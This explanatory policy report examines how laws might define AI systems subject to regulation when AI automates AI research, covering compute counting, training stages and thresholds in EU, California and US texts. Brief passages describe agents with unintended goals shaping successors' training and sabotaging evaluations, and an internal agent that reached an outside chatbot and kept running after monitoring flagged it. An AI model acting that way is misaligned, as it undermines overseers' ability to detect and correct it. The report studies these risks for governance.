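# Defining which AI systems to regulate when AI automates AI research: compute thresholds, training categories and capability tests

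## What a definition has to do, and what automating AI research means

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and engineering, such as writing training code, designing experiments and running them. The companies that build the most advanced systems already do a good deal of this, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some legislators and policy researchers want to attach legal duties to this work, such as reporting, outside testing and perhaps limits on how far it may go. Any such law needs a definition that lets companies, regulators and courts tell which systems, training runs, activities or firms the duties cover. This definition is hard to write because the process that causes concern is spread through a whole company, and a statute has to rely on facts that somebody can establish.

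### How a model is made

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train a model, developers start with random parameters and run a program that repeatedly makes small adjustments to them using a huge number of examples. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is the model's training compute, and each operation is called a FLOP.

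The first and usually broadest stage of training is pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing and code. This gives the model general abilities that developers can use for many purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such broad models foundation models, and the most capable of them frontier models.

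Post-training comes next and shapes what the model can do. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The research institute Epoch AI points out in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that real training doesn't divide neatly into two stages. A statute that relies on the terms "pre-training" and "post-training" therefore depends on a distinction that isn't clear-cut in practice.

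Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and the ability to work through many steps or in many copies at once. People in the field call a model that works this way an agent. Without further training, the same model can answer a student's question in one scaffold and work as a team of a thousand programmers in another.

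### What AI research consists of

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments to keep them from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. Epoch AI divides the work more finely, into over sixty tasks in six categories. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the categories cover choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them.

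Somebody also has to make higher-level decisions, such as whether to approve an expensive training run, whether a model is safe enough to use, and whether to loosen the monitoring of agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Epoch AI's list covers decisions about research but leaves out safety decisions such as loosening monitoring. For a legislator, these few higher-level decisions probably matter more than most of the sixty tasks.

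A definition that works for researchers can be far too broad for a statute. Toner and colleagues count any scientific or engineering work that improves AI capabilities as AI research, including designing and manufacturing better chips, and they count any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. Those definitions suit a workshop, but in a statute they would cover a chip engineer using a code-completion tool.

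### From assistance to recursive self-improvement

Epoch AI grades each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 2, AI assists by speeding up parts of the task, while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. Task automation is at the high end of this scale. Full automation means that AI systems run the entire research process, including making the decisions.

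A company's level on such a scale varies by research task. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated eleven kinds of research task on a similar five-level scale. Their ratings ranged from the second level to the fourth, and the report concludes that autonomy is better described task by task than for the workflow as a whole. A law that treats whether a company has "automated its research" as a single yes-or-no question ignores these differences between tasks.

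In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Sources disagree about how much human involvement the term allows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for AI accelerating the development of future AI. By that definition, it is well under way. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research reserve the term for when agents inside a company can design and develop their own successors autonomously. A statute that used the term without choosing between these definitions would apply today either to every large developer or to none, depending on how it was read.

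Showing that AI helps with research also doesn't prove that the loop feeds itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates the claim that AI can assist research from the claims that better AI reinforces this assistance and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that takeoff requires each gain in AI's research ability to produce enough extra research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. Whether this happens depends on the whole research system, including computing power and people, rather than on a model reaching some level of intelligence. If that is right, no test of a single model can show whether the loop has started to amplify itself.

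The people who remain in the process may slow it down. Let *p* be the share of the work that AI takes over and *s* the factor by which AI speeds that share up. By Amdahl's law, the whole process then runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go only ten times as fast if people did the rest at their old pace. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which stubborn human tasks keep progress manageable for this reason. Pistillo and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that the more a company has automated, the more each remaining human step slows it down, so competition will push the last people out. The arithmetic is consistent with both arguments. They differ on whether AI can do the remaining tasks at all, and the workshop's participants could not agree on that either.

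Toner and colleagues give two reasons for lawmakers to care about the far end of this range. People understand and control less of the research as AI does more of it, and faster progress leaves less time to notice problems and respond. A person assisted by AI still reads the code, but under full automation nobody would have to read anything, and a self-amplifying loop would also shorten the time available to fix problems. In the worst case that Pistillo and colleagues describe, agents with goals their developers never intended pass those goals on by shaping their successors' training, and sabotage the evaluations that would have exposed the problem. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely extreme scenarios are, but most accepted that they are possible and worth preparing for.

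By late 2026, the automation of research tasks was well advanced, but full automation had not arrived. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working alone, succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found that models' benchmark scores had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Outsiders can't easily check METR's figure because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and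 colleagues, 2026) found no system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, but this finding covers only disclosed systems.

### Target and proxy

Legislators have long faced the same problem in drafting road law. Their target is dangerous driving, but danger depends on the weather, the brakes, how tired the driver is and who is crossing, and nobody can write that down as a number. So they use speed as a proxy, because people can measure it and it tends to go with danger, and they forbid driving above, say, 100 km/h.

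A speed limit is an imperfect proxy for dangerous driving. It is over-inclusive because it catches an alert driver doing 110 on an empty road at noon, and under-inclusive because it misses an exhausted one doing 90 in fog. Legislators accept these errors because drivers can read their speed off the dashboard before breaking the law, and a police officer with a radar gun will get much the same number. Many countries also have a separate offence of dangerous driving for cases the speed limit misses, which courts judge afterwards.

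A definition of automated AI research has to meet similar requirements. It has to cover the cases that carry the risk, without missing too many of them or including too many others. Developers have to know whether it covers them before they have to comply. For example, a duty to notify a regulator before a training run begins cannot depend on a fact that only tests of the finished model will reveal. Someone outside the company also has to be able to check whether the definition applies.

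The definition also has to keep working as technology changes, which is harder for a compute threshold than for a speed limit. A car at 100 km/h carries the same kinetic energy per kilogram as it did in 1960, but no physical law fixes what a model can do after a given number of training operations, and better methods keep changing the relation. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to start from the outcome they want. They also recommend that governments keep a way to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

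These demands conflict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one remarked: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress. That is a fair description of the drawback of any proxy, but a weaker argument against having one, since a company cannot tell when it is about to cross a vague line and a regulator cannot prove that it did. Waiting for an obvious moment to draw the line will not help much either, because the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Any line will therefore be somewhat arbitrary.

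### The model, the training, the activity and the developer

A law can attach its duties to a model, for instance any model with certain abilities; to training of a certain size, kind or purpose; to an activity, such as letting AI agents run experiments without human approval; or to a developer above a certain revenue or research budget. Drafters often mix these. For example, the EU's AI Act and several US texts classify a model by the amount of compute used to train it, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively.

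The choice matters most in awkward cases. Suppose a company builds a mid-sized model, well below any compute threshold, and gives it a little post-training on research tasks. It then runs ten thousand copies in a scaffold and instructs them to find a better way to train the next model. A law about models above a certain size would not apply. A law about training might apply to the post-training, if its drafters wrote it in terms of purpose. A law about the activity would clearly apply, but the regulator would have to find out what the company is doing internally. A law about large developers would apply if the company is rich enough, but it may also cover the company's harmless work on weather forecasting.

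### Why release comes too late

Product law often starts to apply when a product reaches customers. Release is also a reasonable trigger for AI law when the harms are ones that customers suffer or commit, such as fraud with a chatbot's help. Automated research is different because the developer is the user. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. The Indian Express reports that the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased models.

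Inside the company, a research agent has the access of a trusted employee. Sarma and colleagues warn that such agents can reach a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised one could subtly influence the systems built after it. An agent with faulty goals could do the same. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws introduced into a trained model this way are expensive to remove, because the model must be retrained, and that developers may never detect them. A safety report published at release would then come months after the flaws were introduced.

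A model can also harm people outside the company before its release. Pistillo and colleagues trace the first real-world series of bounded loss-of-control incidents, in 2026, to internal deployment, the use of models inside the companies that built them. In one case disclosed by OpenAI, an agent reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The usual model reports would not help a regulator here because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, they cover individual models at public release. A duty triggered by release would never apply to a company's best research model if the company kept it internal permanently.

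Moving the trigger back to internal deployment closes most of this gap, but it can be hard to say when internal deployment begins. During reinforcement learning, a model carries out tasks, sometimes with tools and a network connection, before anyone has decided to deploy it. The start of a large training run is easier to date. The developer also has to estimate in advance how many operations the run will take so that it can reserve the machines.

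## How training compute is counted

Developers can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the machines that will train it. Both methods involve multiplying a few numbers. Deciding which work to count in the total is harder, and that choice can determine whether a law applies to a model.

The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. A fast chip can perform fewer operations in a day than a slower one performs in a month.

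### Counting from the model

The parameter method uses this formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeat passes over the same data. A token is a fragment of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Two are in the forward pass, where the computer makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by an input value and adding the result to a running sum. About four are in the backward pass, where it works out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. The backward pass takes more operations because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the values that pass between the model's layers.

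Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This leaves out some computation that grows with the length of each training text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares this estimate with a detailed calculation that includes the missing computation and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference is about 6%, partly because Meta used very long texts for just 5% of the training.

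Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many smaller networks, called experts. The other experts add no computation for that token, so N should include only the active parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct count is 6 × 10^24, below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold in several US texts. Using all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, above both thresholds.

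The number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute, because a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on more data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked counts for several small models. One with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

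### Counting from the machines

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, and the time they run. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and achieves 40% of it. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

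50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The 40% is the chips' utilisation, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. The run above would use 2.3 × 10^26 operations at 60% utilisation and 9.7 × 10^25 at 25%, just below the US threshold. The developer can only forecast utilisation before training starts.

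A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Halving the number of bits used for each number lets the chip do about twice as many operations per second. With 25,000 chips, half as many as before, and everything else unchanged, a training run in 16-bit arithmetic takes 7.8 × 10^25 operations. In 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the chips would do 1.6 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days. A developer who still used the 16-bit speed in the formula would count only half of them.

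The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This seems reasonable for the usual formats, since Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. It is harder to defend for experimental models with one-bit parameters, which replace most multiplications with additions that use much less energy. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such models. But they get this figure by comparing the operations' energy use, and a law that counts operations would count an addition the same as a multiplication.

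California's frontier AI statute counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers are stored in a form of scientific notation. On a literal reading, a developer could keep some training out of the EU count by doing it in integers.

For 23 models whose developers published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The methods may differ partly because developers short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips do eight operations per parameter and token rather than six. A count of everything the chips did would be a third higher, although the extra operations don't train the model any further.

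The hardware method counts all computation on the developer's own machines, but it can't easily separate different kinds of work that share chips, and it can't measure work on another company's machines. The parameter method can separate the stages of training, but it requires details of the model and data that companies prefer to keep secret. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

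### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, says that this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other activities meant to improve the model before deployment. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. California's clause counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

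The same model can fall above or below a compute threshold, depending on which items are counted. The following figures, in units of 10^25 FLOP, describe a hypothetical model near a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with a tenth as much compute would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same way.

| Work | Compute | Running total | European Commission's rules | California's clause |
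|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 7.1 | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning: updates to the model | 0.5 | 7.6 | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning: trial runs | 1.5 | 9.1 | Included under the general rule | Probably included |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 | 10.1 | Included | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory runs | 3.0 | 13.1 | Mostly exempt | Not mentioned |

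If a law counted only pre-training compute, this model would be 30% below the threshold. Including synthetic data would put it just above, and including exploratory runs would put it well above.

Fine-tuning usually adds little to a model's training compute, but reinforcement learning can add much more. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning added about 1% to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. They put post-training at about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and say they would not have expected such a share a year earlier.

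Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to trial runs, in which the model attempts its tasks. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter, while training on that token takes six. If the developer trains on every attempt, the trial runs use a third as much compute as the training updates. If it generates nine attempts for every one it trains on, they use three times as much, as in the table.

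In extreme cases, the trial runs use nearly all the training compute. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which trained by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. A rule that counted only updates to the model would miss over 99% of that compute. Erben and colleagues would count the search because it produces training material specific to that model. The Commission's general rule implies the same, although it exempts the training of a separate reward model, which grades the attempts.

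**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If the data is private, the European Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded text. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten has to count all 100. A model with 400 billion active parameters uses two operations per parameter for each token, so generating 12.5 trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP, the amount shown in the table. That equals the EU's entire threshold.

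Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Through this loophole, a developer could apparently remove 10^25 operations from its total by publishing the dataset. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data. They argue that it works much like text written by people and that auditors would struggle to trace its origin, but they concede that the recital suggests it should be counted.

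**Failed and exploratory runs.** Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to find out which methods work. Erben and colleagues treat these experiments as contributions to general knowledge and exclude them from the count. The European Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research as an example. It also exempts failed experiments in generating synthetic data, if the developer discards the results.

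That wording fits a laboratory where people read the results. If AI agents run the experiments, interpret them and change the training code, humans are no longer the ones learning the lessons, or not the only ones. Read literally, the exemption then stops applying, and the general rule would bring the exploratory compute into the total. The invented model's total would rise from 1.0 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^26 only because AI agents had taken over reading the results. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and the guidelines don't address the case. But the effect might be useful in a law aimed at automated research, since the count would rise as people did less of the work.

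**Merged models.** Developers can combine the parameters of several trained models into one. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters. Erben and colleagues agree when the models have different specialisms, but they count any shared ancestor only once. Suppose two models start from the same base, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each receives another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The merged model's total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP if the base counts once, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and 1.5 × 10^25 if it counts twice, which is above it.

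They are less strict when a developer uses existing models as the starting experts of a mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the compute of the largest model, because combining models adds less ability than the total compute suggests. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's rule prevents this but overstates what the combined model can do.

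**Distillation.** In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The European Commission exempts the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and it processes 10 trillion tokens to produce training material for a student with 30 billion parameters. Running the teacher takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student on those tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24. The student's total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty-one times the threshold.

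One argument for the exemption is that a teacher model can help train dozens of students, so counting its full training compute toward each would put some very weak models above the threshold. Erben and colleagues also see no reliable way to work out how much of a helper model's training compute contributes to another model's ability. But under the exemption, the count for a distilled model leaves out its teacher's training compute, the largest part of the compute behind it.

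### The EU's rules and California's clause

California's clause leaves most of these questions open. It doesn't mention synthetic data, model merging or teacher models, and it doesn't specify how to estimate compute or what margin of error is acceptable. The clause itself also doesn't define which modifications are "material". Developers well above 10^26 operations can ignore these gaps, but those near the threshold have to guess how a court would read the clause.

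The clause is clearer about later training. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning the following year, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold. A drafter could instead set a separate threshold for later training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did this for fine-tuned versions of models it already covered. Its final version set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, according to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues.

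The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, nearly copies California's clause but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". It defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a new feature. Those changes may matter for safety, but they can take almost no training compute, so a developer can't use the definition to decide which further training to count.

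The European Commission gives developers far more detail, although its guidelines aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. It accepts either method of estimation. It also uses two different totals, so the same model can have two correct figures for its training compute. For the lower line of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, a developer counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 line, the developer uses the broader cumulative total.

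Developers must document their assumptions, and their estimate must be, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A good-faith report of 8 × 10^24 would therefore be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the line. Some tolerance is hard to avoid because the two methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4. If the true figure is their geometric mean, each method is off by less than 20%. Erben and colleagues regard errors of this size as minor because legislators have placed their lines a factor of ten apart. Such errors are minor for most models, but a developer that wants to avoid the law's duties can plan its training run to end just below the line.

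These counting rules appear to be unchanged since July 2025. The Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), showed no revision in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, gives later dates for the guidelines but reports the same 10^23 criterion and no new counting method.

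### Where one training run ends

Every count so far depends on a model's training run having a beginning and an end. That was roughly true when a developer pre-trained a model, fine-tuned it briefly and released it. Companies now keep training their models after release and reuse old parameters in new ones. Erben and colleagues warn that it is becoming hard to identify a separate "training run" or the point at which a modified model becomes a new one.

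The European Commission treats a model's development as beginning with the large pre-training run. Anything the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of that development. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning every quarter. After a year the total is exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the model crosses the EU's threshold during the fifth quarter. If each update counted as a separate run, the model would never cross it, because no single stage uses more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

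Compute is harder to count when a company develops several versions of one model. It might spend 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a base model and then 10^25 on each of five versions, one for customer service, one for research and so on. Each version would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is below the US threshold, but the whole family would have taken 1.3 × 10^26, which is above it. The Commission interprets later development as part of the same model, which suggests adding the compute for all five versions. But its general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and training the customer service version contributed nothing to the research version's.

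If a company starts a new pre-training run from random parameters, the compute count starts again at zero. If it starts from an old model's parameters, the Commission also counts the compute used to produce them. A line of models that always builds on its predecessor will therefore eventually cross any fixed threshold, even if the oldest training no longer contributes much. The company can avoid this by distilling the old model into one that starts from random parameters. It must then count the compute used to run the old model, but the compute used to train that model and its predecessors is exempt.

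Automated research also blurs the boundary between training a model and using it. Suppose a company's agents spend a month running experiments, and the company then trains its next model on records of their best work. Those records are private synthetic data, so under the Commission's rule the forward passes that generated them would count, including those for records the company discarded. The company could reply that the recital covers only activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and that it ran the agents to get research results. If it never trained on the records, the forward passes wouldn't count, because existing thresholds ignore inference, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. The same work could therefore add a great deal to a model's total or nothing, depending on what the company did with the records afterwards.

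## Compute thresholds in laws and bills

Since 2023, American drafters have repeatedly used a threshold of 10^26 operations, while the EU has set its threshold at 10^25.

### The case for compute

Developers have to estimate training compute in advance, so a law can require them to notify a regulator or write a safety plan before a model exists. AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made this argument in a 2024 paper on compute thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, developed it in an article for the Institute for Law and AI. They add that compute is quantifiable, that a regulator can check it after training, and that nobody can train a model without it.

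Scaling laws are the reason to expect risk to rise with compute. They describe how a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, with data and parameters increasing to match. Practical abilities improve less smoothly with compute. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

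Some researchers think such jumps come from the way people score the tests. If a model's success rate at each step of a ten-step calculation improves from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole calculation right rises from 11% to 60%, so a modest improvement looks like a jump. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a nearly right answer may be useless. Both views give some support to a compute threshold. If the jumps are real, the largest models are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. If the jumps come from the scoring, compute predicts ability better than the test scores suggest.

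A high threshold also spares small developers, because compute costs money. The chip from the earlier hardware example can do 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that, or 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, therefore needs about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. A university group with $1 million could buy less than a hundredth of the compute needed to reach the American threshold.

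Pistillo and colleagues want a compute threshold to work as a filter that picks out models for closer examination, with some means of updating it. They don't claim that compute measures danger. Because the threshold is only a filter, it is easier to accept that it will catch some harmless models, provided the first duty is fairly light, such as filing a report or running some tests. Banning every model above the threshold would require a much stronger link between compute and harm.

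They also expect compute to matter in court cases where no formal threshold applies. A judge could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen a harm.

### The texts side by side

The table covers one revoked order, four laws and five federal proposals. "Not confirmed" means that published summaries of the text don't establish a compute figure.

| Text | Compute threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
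|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters | Reports to the Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 10^25 floating-point operations | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
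| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | 10^26 operations | Safety framework and incident reports for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Not confirmed | Annual independent audits | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
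| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | 10^26 operations | Compulsory federal evaluation programme | Pending in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports, with frameworks and audits for larger developers | Pending in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Not confirmed | Independent verification; government power to block dangerous models | Proposal by one of the original sponsors |
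| MONITOR Act (Schiff, December 2026) | Not confirmed | Government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, December 2026) | Not confirmed | Government testing before internal or external deployment | Discussion draft |

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Pistillo and colleagues call it the first working example of a compute threshold. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training. It also had to report who held the model's parameters, how it protected them, and what happened when testers tried to make the model do dangerous things.

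The order set a separate threshold of 10^23, a thousandth of the general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The drafters evidently thought a model could be dangerous in biology while still small by the standards of language models.

Companies also had to report large computing clusters, whether or not anyone was training a large model on them. The threshold covered any cluster in a single data centre with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at this threshold would contain about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. At 40% utilisation, it could train a model using 10^26 operations in 29 days.

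All these figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definitions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but other drafters had already copied the number.

### How the EU's presumption works

The AI Act has a special class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", for models with high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but the developer can try to overturn that presumption.

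A company that develops a model and puts it on the market, which the Act calls a provider, must first notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. If a company commits on 1 March to a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will last until August, it must notify the Commission by the middle of March, although the run won't pass the 10^25 threshold for months.

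The provider can send a rebuttal with its notification, arguing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that used its compute badly might submit benchmark results showing that its model is far behind the leading models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. The article on this procedure does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides. A successful rebuttal removes only the extra duties for systemic risk, so the provider still has to meet the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation.

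The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. An annex to the Act lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results, the number of users, how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but it has to wait at least six months after the designation and give new reasons.

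This power matters for automated research because the Commission can use it to make up for the weaknesses of a compute count. If the distilled model in the earlier example, which fell just below the threshold, turned out to be an excellent research agent, the Commission could designate it based on its autonomy and tools. California's statute has no such procedure. It doesn't cover a model below 10^26 operations, however capable, and a developer above that threshold can't avoid the statute by showing that its model is harmless.

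Designation is slower than a threshold, though, because somebody has to notice the model first. The Act may also miss a model that never leaves the company, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company that kept its best research model permanently internal could make a serious argument that the exclusion covers it, but the Commission might answer that the model helps the company provide products to European customers.

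### The state laws

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics argued that a threshold nobody could update would eventually catch routine models and miss smaller ones trained by more efficient methods. Newsom similarly warned in his veto message that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

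A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold was no longer the main point of dispute because the duties attached to it were much lighter. The Carnegie Endowment describes a general shift in state bills after the veto, away from liability and towards transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and New York's law apply only to developers.

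SB 53 applies to a company from the first day of a training run intended to cross the compute threshold, however little compute the company has used by then. In the text published by CounselStack, a frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and abandoned it during the first week would still have initiated the training.

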